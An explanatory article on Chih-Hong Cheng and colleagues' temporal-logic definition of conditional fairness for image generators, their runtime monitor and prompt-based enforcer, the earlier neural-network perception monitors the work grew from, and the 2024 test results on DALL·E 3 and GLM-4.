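# Cheng and co-authors on specifying, measuring and enforcing fairness in generative AI

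## The paper, its versions and the perception monitors it grew from

Conditional fairness is a definition of fair output for generative AI, which makes images or text on request. The computer scientist Chih-Hong Cheng and four co-authors proposed it in April 2024, along with a method for checking a system against the definition and another for correcting the system while people use it. The definition limits how long a group may be absent from the output. For example, if an image generator draws one poor person after another and no woman appears for longer than a limit chosen in advance, the generator counts as unfair. The researchers' software tries to prevent this by adding an instruction to a user's prompt shortly before the limit is reached.

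Engineers apply most older methods for fair machine learning while building a model, by rebalancing the training data, changing the learning algorithm or adjusting the model's predictions. Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, argue that such methods do not suit a generator that people can reach only as a web service, because those people have neither its training data nor a realistic chance of retraining it. The company that runs the generator may well have both, so the argument applies to everyone else. It is also weaker against methods that adjust predictions, since these need no access to a model's internals, and adding words to a prompt somewhat resembles them.

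The other difficulty is that a generator has no single task. A model that scores loan applications makes one kind of decision, and one can define fairness in terms of that decision. An image generator draws business leaders, poor people and motorcycles. Gender balance doesn't apply to motorcycles, and a generator may do well on one sort of person and badly on another. In the authors' trials, women appeared regularly among successful business leaders and much more rarely among poor people. The authors therefore always judge fairness within one kind of content, which they call the condition, and this is why they use the word "conditional".

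### Versions and authors

The first preprint, of 25 April 2024, was titled "Formal Specification, Assessment, and Enforcement of Fairness for Generative AIs", and the title stayed the same through the third version of 6 May. The fourth version, in August 2024, was renamed *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* and listed Cheng, Harald Ruess, Changshun Wu and Xingyu Zhao as authors. The fifth and last version, in August 2025, restored Saddek Bensalem as an author and has the title of the published paper, *Runtime Monitoring and Enforcement of Conditional Fairness in Generative AIs* by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026). The paper was presented at the 25th International Conference on Runtime Verification in Graz, Austria, and appears on pages 73 to 91 of volume 16087 of the Lecture Notes in Computer Science. (Chalmers University of Technology dates the proceedings paper 2026 in its records,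 although the conference was RV 2025.) The emphasis of the titles shifted from specification towards monitoring and enforcement during use, but the main claims hardly changed, and the published abstract matches that of August 2024 almost word for word.

Cheng is a professor at the University of Oldenburg in Germany and also works part-time at Chalmers in Sweden. According to the University of Oldenburg's profile *Chih-Hong Cheng*, he took his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich and then worked mainly in research centres, both public, including fortiss and Fraunhofer IKS, and industrial, including ABB and DENSO. Wu works at Grenoble Alpes University and Zhao at the University of Warwick. The published paper lists Bensalem's affiliation as CSX-AI in Grenoble and Ruess's as SRI International.

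The paper's approach fits the conference's subject, runtime verification, which is the branch of computer science that checks what a system does as it runs. Other formal methods try to prove in advance that every possible run will be correct. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025), which opens the same volume, also studies how to monitor and enforce fairness over time, using sequences of coin tosses with shifting biases as its model.

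### From images to a string of numbers

Cheng and his co-authors define a generator as a function that takes a text prompt and returns an image, which is a grid of pixels with three colour values each. Many clients call the service one after another, possibly without end. For prompts p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the generator returns img₁, img₂, img₃ and so on. The authors put all these images in a single endless sequence, ordered by time regardless of who requested them. They work with images for simplicity and say that the scheme adapts easily to text.

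The model treats the generator as a mathematical function, which always returns the same image for the same prompt. Real image generators draw at random, and the paper's own trials depend on that randomness when they repeat a prompt and get different people. The model also combines all users' requests into a single sequence. If two users take turns asking for a business leader while the generator alternates strictly between men and women, the combined sequence is evenly split, but one user receives only men and the other only women.

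To describe such a sequence precisely, the authors classify what each image shows with what they call a concept grouping function, which maps an image to one of a few whole numbers. The number 0 always means "unrelated". For gender, 1 stands for female and 2 for male, and 0 covers pictures without a person and people whose gender the classifier cannot recognise. For age, 1 is a child, 2 an adult and 3 an elderly person. The condition comes from a function of the same kind, with 1 for a person who is not poor and 2 for one who is.

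The authors apply these functions to fourteen pictures of poor people that ChatGPT 4.0 made with the image model DALL·E 3. The first picture shows a poor elderly man, so its values are 2 for poverty, 2 for gender and 3 for age. The sixth picture shows a figure from behind and has a gender value of 0, and the authors leave it out when they assess the balance of women and men.

The gender function reduces a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which holds more than three million numbers, to one of three possible values. This makes the requirement easy to state, and checking it takes little computation, but the whole method relies on what the classifier reports. Cheng and co-authors use an image-recognition model called moondream to supply the values. They describe the categories as simplified, and in their trials they treat gender as binary and judge it by the face.

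### "Eventually" and "always eventually"

Once each image is represented by a number, fairness becomes a question about patterns in a sequence of numbers. Such patterns can be described in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. It adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. "Eventually P", written ◇P, is true of a sequence if P holds at some position in it. "Always P", written □P, is true if P holds at every position. "Always eventually P", written □◇P, is true if, from every position, P holds there or at a later one. In an infinite sequence, this means that P holds infinitely often.

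Let P be "the image shows a woman". If the first picture shows a woman and every later one shows a man, the sequence satisfies "eventually P" but not "always eventually P". If women instead appear at positions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the sequence satisfies "always eventually P", because there is always another woman to come. But only seven of the first million pictures show a woman, which few people would call fair. Cheng and co-authors therefore also use an idea from metric interval temporal logic, a variant that Rajeev Alur, Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger published in 1996, in which "eventually" has a deadline. Each group must then reappear within a set number of relevant images.

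A deadline also makes it possible to detect violations while a service is running. Anyone monitoring the service has seen only the beginning of the image sequence. The first picture of a woman confirms "eventually a woman", but no run of men, however long, refutes it, because the next picture may show a woman. No finite run of images can either confirm or refute "always eventually a woman". With a deadline, a gap longer than the limit is a violation regardless of what later images show.

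A monitor follows the system's outputs during use and checks them against the requirement. An enforcer intervenes to keep the system from breaking the requirement. Here it adds an instruction to the prompt, for instance that the person should be a woman, but only when a deadline is close. Cheng and his co-authors call the combination of monitor and enforcer a "fairness shield". In 2023, Henzinger and other colleagues had already monitored fairness at runtime by assuming that the system is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state, and estimating averages. Cheng's group looks at the longest gap instead of the average, and enforces fairness as well as monitoring it.

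### What came from the perception networks

Cheng had been building monitors for neural networks for years before the fairness preprint, mostly for automated driving. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) addresses the problem that a classifier returns an answer even for an input unlike anything in its training data. In its example, a network labels a scooter as a car. The monitor is built after training, without changing the network, and is meant to warn whenever the network has left its "comfort zone".

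After training the network, they run the training images through it again. For every image that the network classifies correctly, they look at one layer near the output and record which neurons are active (have a value above zero) as a string of ones and zeros. All the strings for one class, such as the stop sign, form that class's comfort zone. New images rarely reproduce a stored string exactly, so they enlarge the zone by adding every string that differs from a stored one in at most γ places. If the zone holds 001 and γ is 1, it grows to include 101, 011 and 000. In use, the monitor takes the string that a new image produces and raises a warning if it is not in the zone of the class that the network has chosen.

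In a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, raising γ from 0 to 2 made the monitor's warnings more reliable but caused it to miss more errors. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With γ at 0, the monitor warned about 7.66% of all images, and 10.70% of those were real errors. With γ at 2, it warned about only 0.6%, and 31.66% of those were real errors. These figures imply that the monitor caught roughly 69% of the network's errors with γ at 0 and about 16% with γ at 2.

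Strings of ones and zeros don't record how strongly a neuron responds. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (2019), by Henzinger, Anna Lukina and Christian Schilling, keeps some of that information by storing the smallest and largest value each neuron produced on the training data. Together these ranges form a box. If one neuron stayed between 0.2 and 0.9 in training and another between 1 and 3, an input that gives 0.5 and 4.1 lies outside the box because 4.1 is above the second neuron's range. Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) treats the range monitor and the on-off monitor as two cases of one general construction. *BAM*, posted by Wu, He and colleagues on 27 March 2024, adapted the box monitor to object detectors, the networks that find and label the things in a picture. It sorted the internal features of familiar objects into clusters, put a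 box around each cluster and rejected detections that fell outside all the boxes, again without retraining. Wu's co-authors included Cheng and Bensalem, and four weeks later the three of them posted the fairness preprint with two other people.

Both the fairness monitor and the perception monitors reduce something too complex to specify directly, such as a photograph or a layer of neurons, to a small abstract value, which a separate component checks without changing the model. But the perception monitors read numbers from inside the network, which the customer of a hosted generator cannot get. Only the fairness monitor treats the model as a true black box, because it needs just the prompts and the finished images.

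The standard of comparison also has a different source. A perception network's comfort zone is derived from its training data, so nobody has to write down what a normal stop sign looks like. For fairness, a person has to choose the groups, the condition and the deadline, which can't be derived from data. A perception monitor also mostly judges one input at a time, whereas no single picture can be unfair in Cheng's sense. Some of the perception work does look across inputs, though. The 2018 paper already treats frequent warnings as a sign that the incoming data have shifted, and *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021), which Cheng co-wrote, describes a monitor that links objects across consecutive images.

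The largest change from the perception monitors to the fairness system is the move from warning to correction. A perception monitor flags or rejects a result and leaves the rest of the vehicle to deal with it, while the fairness system changes what the generator will draw next. Its results are less certain, however. In 2018 Cheng and colleagues could guarantee that every pattern reported as unseen really was unseen, because the monitor only looks up a string in a stored set. The fairness monitor relies on a classifier that may misclassify a face, and the correction works only if the generator follows the added instruction.

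Cheng has since worked more on generative models. *LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the boxes to a fine-tuned language model to filter out questions beyond its field. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies a model's answers against small changes to an input image. It first sorts the answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, much as a concept grouping function sorts pictures. In 2026 Cheng co-wrote a paper on generative AI in automotive engineering and another, *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026), on robots that follow spoken or written commands. *OGAM* describes a monitor that stopped 87 to 100% of failing runs across four robot-control models, but also stopped 3 to 5% of successful ones.

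## How the fairness requirements are defined

Judging fairness within a condition reveals imbalances that an overall count would hide. Suppose half of a generator's pictures of people show wealthy women and the other half show poor men. Women make up half of the total, but a user who asks for a poor person never gets a woman. Cheng and colleagues do not give a fixed list of conditions, because the relevant ones depend on what people use the generator for.

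### Removing the irrelevant images

The infinite sequence includes images from all kinds of requests, so the definitions first filter it. The operation rm(sequence, cgf, S) deletes each image whose value under the concept grouping function cgf is in the set S. The authors apply it twice, first with the function for the condition, cgf₁, to delete every image that does not have the required value cg, and then with the function for the attribute, cgf₂, to delete every image with the value 0. The authors then renumber the remaining images consecutively as img′₁, img′₂ and so on.

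Here is a made-up sequence of eight images, with "poor" as the condition and gender as the attribute:

| Image | Content | Poverty value | Gender value | New number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor woman | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Motorcycle | 0 | 0 | removed |
| 3 | Poor man | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Wealthy woman | 1 | 1 | removed |
| 5 | Poor person seen from behind | 2 | 0 | removed |
| 6 | Poor man | 2 | 2 | 3 |
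| 7 | Poor man | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | Poor woman | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The remaining gender values are 1, 2, 2, 2, 1. The two poor women were seven places apart and are now four places apart. The wealthy woman does not meet the condition, so she does not interrupt the run of men.

The condition depends on the finished picture, not the prompt. If a user asks for a poor person and the classifier labels the person in the picture as well off, the picture is excluded from the assessment. Pictures of unrecognisable people are also excluded, which leaves a loophole. A generator could draw a thousand poor people from behind between one woman and the next, and the distance between the two women would still be 1.

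### Eventual appearance and bounded repetition

Let CG be the number of groups, not counting the value 0. A sequence satisfies eventual appearance if

∀k ∈ {1, …, CG}: ∃m ≥ 1: cgf₂(img′ₘ) = k.

The requirement is that every group k appears at some position m. For gender, the sequence 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 meets it by the second image, whatever comes later. Age has three values, and the sequence 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 meets the requirement only at the fifth image, when the first child appears.

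Bounded repeated appearance adds a deadline βₖ for each group k. Every group must meet both of these requirements:

- ∃m: 1 ≤ m ≤ βₖ and cgf₂(img′ₘ) = k
- ∀m ≥ 1: if cgf₂(img′ₘ) = k, then ∃n: m < n ≤ m + βₖ and cgf₂(img′ₙ) = k

The upper line sets a deadline for the group's first appearance, and the lower line starts a new deadline after each appearance. Together they forbid any run of βₖ relevant images without group k. In the sequence 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, women meet a bound of 4 but break a bound of 3, because three men in a row follow the first woman. (The paper's text speaks of bounding the "minimum distance" between appearances, but the formula limits every distance, and so the largest.)

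The second version of the preprint used a single bound for all groups. By the fourth version, it used a vector with a bound for each group. For example, someone who wants an adult in any three consecutive pictures, and a child and an elderly person in any ten, would set the vector for child, adult and elderly to (10, 3, 10).

Some vectors cannot be satisfied by any sequence, even when the shares they require add up to less than one. Suppose groups A, B and C have bounds of 2, 3 and 1,000, which require shares of a half, a third and a thousandth. C must keep reappearing, and A must appear in every two consecutive images, so any C after the first image must have an A on each side. The three images A, C, A then contain no B, which violates B's bound of 3.

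Cheng and colleagues show that when all groups share one bound β, it cannot be smaller than CG, the number of groups. Any β consecutive images must contain every group, so four groups, for example, need a β of at least four. If β equals CG, the only way to comply is to repeat the groups in a fixed order forever.

Both definitions also assume that relevant images never run out. If users stopped asking for images of poor people, no relevant image would follow the last one of a poor woman, and the sequence would fail only because the requests had stopped. This is one reason Cheng and co-authors give a separate definition for finite sequences.

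### What a bound allows in the long run

People usually think of fairness in terms of shares and not gaps, and Cheng and colleagues link the two with a short proof. A group that reappears at least once in every β images has a long-run share of at least 1/β. One group's share is largest when the other CG − 1 groups all stay at that minimum, which leaves it with 1 − (CG − 1)/β. Subtracting the minimum share 1/β gives the largest possible difference between two groups:

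1 − (CG − 1)/β − 1/β = 1 − CG/β.

The last term in the printed proof should be 1/β instead of CG/β, but the stated result is correct. It holds if the shares settle to fixed values as the sequence grows.

With two groups and a bound of 5, the largest possible difference between the groups' shares is 1 − 2/5, or 60 percentage points, so a generator may draw four men for every woman indefinitely and still count as fair. With four demographic groups and a bound of 50, which Cheng and co-authors use in one of their examples, it may draw one group 47 times in a row and then each of the others once, for shares of 94%, 2%, 2% and 2%.

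A tighter bound doesn't solve this neatly. For two groups, a common bound of 2 forces strict alternation between women and men, while a bound of 3 allows two men for every woman. No whole number lies between 2 and 3, so no common bound means "roughly equal". Equal shares do not guarantee short gaps either. A generator that keeps alternating between 1,000 women and 1,000 men has equal shares in the long run but breaks every bound up to 1,000.

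### A generator without memory

A reasonable first approximation to an image model that answers every request afresh is a generator that picks the group for each relevant image at random, with fixed probabilities and without regard to earlier images. What follows is a consequence of the definitions, but Cheng and co-authors do not state it.

Such a generator satisfies eventual appearance with probability 1 for any group whose probability p is above zero. The chance that the group is missing from the first n images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the generator draws a woman once in a thousand images on average, the chance of seeing no woman is 37% in the first thousand images and about 0.005% in the first ten thousand. Women also keep appearing, so the generator satisfies "always eventually" as well. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic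 Fairness*, make the same distinction for coins. They call a coin "qualitatively fair" if heads and tails both recur for ever, and "algorithmically fair" if about half the tosses come up heads, so a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses on average is fair only in the qualitative sense.

With bounds, the result is reversed. Unless the generator draws only women, it breaks every finite bound with probability 1, even if it is perfectly balanced. If the sequence is split into blocks of β images, each block independently has a chance of (1 − p)^β of containing no woman. That chance is above zero, so such a block eventually turns up. At 50/50 and with a bound of 5, the first run of five images without a woman takes 62 images on average, and the first run of five images all of one gender takes 31.

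The average wait for a run of β images without a woman is ((1 − p)^−β − 1)/p. The table compares a balanced generator with one that draws women a fifth of the time:

| Common bound β | Most uneven split allowed | Average wait, 50% women | Average wait, 20% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80/20 | 62 images | 10 images |
| 10 | 90/10 | 2,046 images | 42 images |
| 20 | 95/5 | about 2.1 million images | 429 images |

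Both generators eventually fail at every bound, so an endless sequence from either one counts as "unfair". They differ sharply in how long they take to fail. Raising the bound lets a balanced generator run much longer before it fails, but it also allows a more lopsided split.

Eventual appearance is therefore a very weak requirement, but no memoryless generator with more than one group can guarantee bounded repetition, because that requires taking account of earlier outputs. A plain image model does not do this across different users' requests, so the enforcer uses counters to keep track.

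Computer scientists met much the same difficulty with schedulers, the programs that decide which process or agent acts next. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in Omega Regular Games*, point out that a component can meet a requirement to respond "eventually" and still be useless in practice, because nothing limits how long it takes. Alur and Henzinger had already proposed, in *Finitary Fairness*, that every run of the system must have some bound on how long an action can wait, although nobody needs to know the bound in advance. A memoryless generator cannot meet even this requirement, because its longest gap grows without limit. *Adversarial Scheduling in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2008) defines a fixed worst-case bound for schedulers but calls it "far too restrictive" for those that choose at random, which it requires only to give each agent a positive probability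 of eventually getting a turn.

Cheng and colleagues define fairness by the worst case. They say that generative AI is complex and fairness is hard to specify, so they settle for ruling out the worst outcome. This choice also makes their enforcement scheme possible, because it sets a deadline that determines when the software steps in. The August 2024 text mentions the average distance between appearances as another possible measure, and an earlier version lists it as future work.

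One good argument for worst-case requirements does not depend on how hard fairness is to specify. Someone who looks at twenty pictures doesn't benefit from a balance that emerges only over a million. A bound of 5 guarantees that any five consecutive relevant images include both women and men. But the sequence combines all users' images, so those five may have gone to five different people.

*Algorithmic fairness* distinguishes outcome fairness, which is the average of the results, from bias fairness, which is the average of the probabilities behind them. A generator with a 50/50 chance of producing a man or a woman has perfect bias fairness at every moment, even in the middle of a run of five men. Bounded repetition concerns only outcomes. It is a sensible requirement for a service that promises variety, but a single breach is poor evidence that the underlying model is biased.

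### Neutral prompts and inherent fairness

The definitions so far apply to the images, regardless of what users typed. If half the users ask for a woman and half ask for a man, the output may be balanced because of the prompts rather than the generator. Cheng and colleagues therefore also define fairness for the generator itself. A generator is inherently fair if its output satisfies the fairness requirement whenever all the images meet the condition and all the prompts are neutral. "Generate an image of a poor person" is neutral about gender and age, while "Generate an image of an economically disadvantaged young lady" hints at both.

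Turning "hint" into a formula proved difficult. In the second version of the preprint, a prompt is biased if the image that follows it always has the same group value, whatever text came before the prompt. The fourth version drops the preceding text and calls a prompt p biased if

∃cg ∈ {1, …, CG}: cgf(G(p)) = cg,

where G is the generator. This says only that the prompt's image has some group value. Since G returns one fixed image for each prompt, any prompt that yields a recognisable man or woman meets the description. "Generate an image of a poor person" becomes biased towards men as soon as its image shows a man. For gender, the only neutral prompts left are those that produce motorcycles, people seen from behind and the like, and their images all drop out before anyone assesses fairness. The authors' explanation beside the formula still says that a biased prompt guarantees a particular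 value, so the formula has probably lost something in the rewriting.

The older wording avoids this problem but has another. If a generator draws a man for every prompt, every prompt leads to the same value regardless of the preceding text, so every prompt counts as biased. No sequence of neutral prompts then exists to serve as a counterexample, so the generator counts as inherently fair. This happens because, under this definition, whether a prompt contains a hint depends on the image, and a steering prompt and a prejudiced generator have the same effect on the image.

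A footnote to the definition allows for relaxations such as a probabilistic guarantee. For example, a prompt could count as biased towards women if it produces a woman at least 95% of the time. That would suit real generators, but the test would miss the most biased ones. If a model drew men in 96% of its pictures of poor people, the plain request for a poor person would count as biased towards men and be left out of the test. A more promising approach is to judge the wording of the prompt separately from the image, and Cheng and co-authors propose a language model as the judge. This comes closer to what they mean by a hint, but it also makes inherent fairness depend on another AI model, whose judgments may reflect assumptions about, say, whether "nurse" suggests a woman.

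### Counting shares instead of gaps

*Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (Buda, Primiero and colleagues, 2026) introduces CTLF, a different logic that starts from the shares. CTLF describes a series of outputs as a tree, in which each branching point stands for the next image and each branch for one of its possible values. The formula □_q φ is true at a point in the tree if φ has held for at least a share q of the images so far. Another operator, †_q, is true if at least a share q of the possible continuations end in the intended distribution.

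Their example repeats the prompt "Give me a picture of an engineer" six times and aims for three men and three women. Each image has two possible values, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible series. Suppose the first four images show two men and two women. The last two can then be man–man, man–woman, woman–man or woman–woman. Only the two mixed continuations give three of each, so Buda and colleagues put the probability of a fair ending at one half, which treats all four continuations as equally likely. If the generator drew each image independently and drew men three times out of four, as in the training data of their example, the probability would be 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. The authors name weighted branches as future work.

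A series of six images can meet the requirement of one approach and fail that of the other. The series man, man, man, woman, woman, woman hits the CTLF target exactly but breaks a common bound of 3, because the first three images include no woman. The series man, man, man, woman, man, man has broken no bound of 4 so far, but with five men and one woman it misses the CTLF target.

CTLF needs a series of known length and a target distribution, whereas bounded repetition works on a service that never stops. Buda and colleagues also use a different remedy, removing surplus images afterwards, which can be wasteful. If a series of twelve images shows nine men and three women, the largest balanced selection has six images, so half of the output is discarded. Their software was still under development when they published, so there is no trial on a real generator to compare with the experiments of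 Cheng's group.

### Who chooses the groups and the bounds

In the definitions of Cheng's group, the user of the method chooses the condition, the groups and the bounds. Each choice requires a judgement that neither logic helps to make. A bound β works as a minimum quota because it guarantees a share of at least 1/β. If a tenth of the workers in an occupation are women, a bound of 10 on women would guarantee at least that share in the pictures, and a bound of 3 would guarantee at least a third. To choose between these bounds, the user has to decide whether pictures should reflect the workforce or widen people's idea of it.

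Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), discuss who is in a position to answer such questions. They distinguish providers, who make a general-purpose model available to others, from deployers, who build it into a product. Because providers often don't know what people will use the model for, Raman and colleagues ask them mainly to do research and disclose whom they supply. They ask deployers, who are closer to the users, to evaluate the system in its actual setting and share information about who uses it and how. On this view, a schoolbook publisher is better placed to choose a condition and a bound than the company that hosts the image model for everyone.

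But Raman and colleagues are also wary of fixed requirements on outputs, such as a rule that each group's selection rate must reach 80% of another's. They prefer rules that require gathering information. Their objection would apply directly to a single bound that a provider imposed on all its customers. A bound that a deployer sets for one product and revises after looking at the results is easier to defend, although the people shown in the pictures or missing from them still have no say in it.

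## How fairness is measured on finite image sequences, and what was found

An auditor works with a finite sequence of perhaps forty or eighty images. Eventual appearance is easy to apply to such a sequence, since every group only has to appear somewhere in it. Bounded repeated appearance can't be applied as originally defined, because it requires each picture of a woman, for example, to be followed by another. Any finite sequence has a last picture of a woman, so every finite sequence would fail.

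### Judging the end of a sequence

Cheng and colleagues handle the end of a finite sequence with an operator called "weak next", from a version of temporal logic for finite sequences. At the last position, the ordinary statement "P holds next" is false because nothing follows, but the weak version counts as true because P might hold if the sequence continued.

For a sequence of n relevant images, this changes the rule in two ways:

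- If a group appears at position m, it must appear again within β images, unless m + β is greater than n.
- The sequence must be longer than β.

Without the length requirement, a bound of 50 would be a very weak test for ten images, since one woman and one man anywhere among them would satisfy it.

Cheng and co-authors give an example with coloured shapes. The condition is "circle", the groups are blue and yellow, and 11 images remain after irrelevant ones are removed. Both colours have a bound of 6. Every yellow circle except the last is followed by another within six places. The last is at position 8, so its deadline is position 14, three places past the end, and the sequence passes. With a bound of 3, the deadline would be position 11, where the image is not yellow, and the sequence would fail.

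An auditor can also look for the smallest bound that a sequence meets. This is the length of the longest stretch without the group, plus one, and stretches at the beginning and end count too. In the example, the three images after the last yellow circle are enough to rule out any bound below 4, so the benefit of the doubt is quite limited.

A group's share of the images can vary widely for the same smallest bound. If the smallest bound for women is 20 in a sequence of 40 images, the sequence may include only two women, or it may have 19 men followed by 21 women.

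### Covering pairs of attributes

A generator can be fair on gender and on age separately and still never produce an image of an elderly woman. Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical as attributes are added. Ten yes/no attributes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each image shows only one of them.

Cheng and colleagues therefore check attributes two at a time, an idea they take from combinatorial software testing, which Changhai Nie and Hareton Leung surveyed in 2011. A program with many settings has too many configurations to test, but a fault often depends on only a few settings, so testers choose a small set of configurations in which every pair of values occurs. All-pairs coverage applies this to images by dividing the number of value pairs that have appeared by the number that could appear.

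Ten yes/no attributes form 45 pairs with four value combinations each, which makes 180 value pairs. Six images can cover them all. In one image, all ten attributes are "no". In the other five, each attribute is "yes" in exactly three images, and no two attributes have the same three. This is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three images out of five. Any two of these choices overlap, so "yes, yes" occurs for every pair of attributes. Because the choices differ, "yes, no" and "no, yes" occur as well, and the first image supplies "no, no".

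A sequence of images can cover every pair of values and still leave out whole groups of people. Suppose a generator draws a young light-skinned man, an elderly dark-skinned man, a young dark-skinned woman and an elderly light-skinned woman. These four pictures cover every pair of values for age, skin tone and gender, but none shows an elderly dark-skinned woman. Cheng and colleagues say that their definition extends to triples, which would detect this omission but require more images.

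The comparison with software is also imperfect, because a tester needs to trigger a fault only once to find it, while one elderly woman in eighty pictures is hardly fair representation. All-pairs coverage is a form of eventual appearance, so it doesn't measure how often a combination occurs.

### The 2024 tests

Cheng and colleagues tested two systems, both now well out of date: ChatGPT 4.0 with DALL·E 3, and GLM-4 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They used neutral prompts to generate several sequences of at least 40 images each.

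For "successful business leader", the smallest bound for gender was close to 5 in every sequence. For "poor person", women were much rarer and the smallest bound was between 13 and 20. Demographic groups showed a similar pattern. For "successful business leader", the groups kept reappearing, and one sequence even included a Native American leader, in its eleventh picture. For "poor person" and "overweight person", some sequences lacked at least one group, and GLM-4's pictures for the latter prompt showed almost only white people.

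To measure all-pairs coverage, the team had GLM-4 draw sequences of 80 images of a "successful person" and looked at four attributes: demographic group, gender, occupation and whether the person had a fuller figure. Coverage always stayed below 0.4 (below 35%, according to the paper's introduction). In all but one sequence, it mostly levelled off after about 25 images because later images repeated earlier combinations, for example by showing one doctor after another. One sequence ended early because GLM-4 refused to continue.

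The prompt in this test asked for an image "different from previously generated ones". It was neutral in the authors' sense because it favoured no particular group, but it did ask for variety, which makes the low coverage more striking as a failure to follow the request. The wording also makes the test a poor model of a public service, where users don't see each other's pictures or ask for images that differ from them.

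The coverage figure depends heavily on how finely the auditor divides the categories. In a hypothetical case with five demographic groups, two genders, two body types and ten occupations, there are 114 possible value pairs. A generator that shows only five of the occupations, but produces every pair possible with them, covers 69 pairs, or 61%. If the auditor lists twenty occupations instead of ten, the same pictures score 34%. Cheng and colleagues name their four attributes but do not list the values they used in this test, so their coverage of 0.4 is hard to compare with other results. The levelling-off is better evidence because it does not depend on the total number of pairs.

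### What the bounds suggest about shares

A smallest bound of 5 or 15 is hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would produce. Suppose that a generator draws 40 recognisable people independently, each with the same probability of being a woman. The chance that no run of b men occurs is also the chance that the smallest bound for women is at most b, and it can be worked out one image at a time. The results are:

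| Share of women | Median smallest bound | Chance of 4 to 6 | Chance of 13 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 70% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 9 | 17% | 12% |
| 20% | 12 | 3% | 36% |
| 10% | 18 | under 0.1% | 49% |
| 5% | 25 | under 0.1% | 26% |

Rough parity should thus give a bound near 5, while bounds of 13 to 20 fit a generator that draws women about 10 to 20% of the time. Under these assumptions, the contrast between business leaders and poor people is too large to be due to chance. The exact share of women is much less certain, because a single sequence with a bound of 15 could easily come from a generator that draws 5% women, and possibly from one that draws 30%.

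The calculation treats the images as independent, which may not be true if they come from one conversation and the chatbot can take earlier ones into account. It also assumes exactly 40 images, and longer sequences tend to give larger bounds.

A group's absence is even weaker evidence. A group with a 2% share of a generator's output will be missing from 45% of sequences of 40 images, and a group with a 5% share will be missing from 13%. If no Native American appears in 40 images, the generator may never draw Native Americans, or it may draw them about as often as they occur in the population.

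### Errors in the count

Cheng and colleagues report "multiple" sequences without saying how many, and give no confidence intervals. Leaving out unrecognisable people can also skew the count. If a generator tends to show poor women from behind, men will make up a larger share of the remaining pictures than of the whole output.

Classifier mistakes affect a bound more than a share. Suppose three women appear at positions 10, 22 and 34 of a 40-image sequence, so the smallest bound is 12. If the classifier mistakes the middle woman for a man, the bound doubles to 24, the distance between the other two women, while the measured share falls only from 7.5% to 5%. Mistaking men for women hides a bias. If 10% of the people a generator draws are women and the classifier gets 5% of all faces wrong, the measured share of women will be about 14%, and the median smallest bound will fall from 18 to 15.

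Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how often the classifier makes them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a correction method called CLEAM, which reduced the error in measured gender fairness from 4.98% to 0.62% for StyleGAN2, an older face generator. Cheng and colleagues give no error rate for their classifier, moondream, so readers have no basis for a similar correction. According to the institute's summary, changing "a person" to "one person" in a prompt also drastically changed the fairness results for Stable Diffusion, an image model with published weights. The results from a sequence made with one neutral prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt's wording as on the model.

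### Monitors that report their uncertainty

Other work in runtime verification estimates fairness. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that give an interval and a confidence level after every observation, and the interval narrows as data accumulate. For example, if 6 of 40 pictures show women, the observed share is 15%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 7 to 29%. If 20 of 40 do, the interval runs from about 35 to 65%. The two intervals do not overlap, so 40 pictures are enough to distinguish these cases, but not to determine either share precisely.

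Such intervals come with one of two guarantees. A "pointwise" guarantee of 95% means that, at any one time, the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value. But someone who checks after every picture may well see a false alarm eventually, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss. A "uniform" guarantee of 95% means there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series, including future ones, contains the true value. This requires wider intervals, but it is the appropriate guarantee for a monitor that runs continuously and can raise an alarm at any moment.

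Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated bank loans and college admissions, where each monitor update took less than a millisecond. They did not test image generators. Their Markov-chain model assumes fixed probabilities, which would not hold for a hosted model that its provider updates every few weeks.

A confidence interval and a smallest bound differ most clearly over long sequences. After a million images from a perfectly balanced, memoryless generator, an ordinary 95% interval for the share of women would extend about 0.1 percentage points either side of the estimate, while the smallest bound would typically have grown to about 20. Cheng and colleagues found bounds up to that size for "poor person" in far shorter sequences. A smallest bound therefore means little without the length of the sequence.

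*FairMon*, a tool from the 2026 Runtime Verification conference, makes proportions easier to monitor by letting users write requirements directly as conditional probabilities. A requirement that previously took at least five intermediate data streams now takes one line. The proportion of women among pictures of poor people has the same conditional form, so it would be natural to monitor it this way, provided that a classifier supplies the labels.

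### Measurements of newer models

Image models have changed a great deal since 2024, and newer audits mostly measure each group's share of a larger sample. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 photorealistic images from four neutral prompts, using Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The study found "highly polarized defaults" in gender and skin tone, so prompts that mentioned neither still did not produce an even mix.

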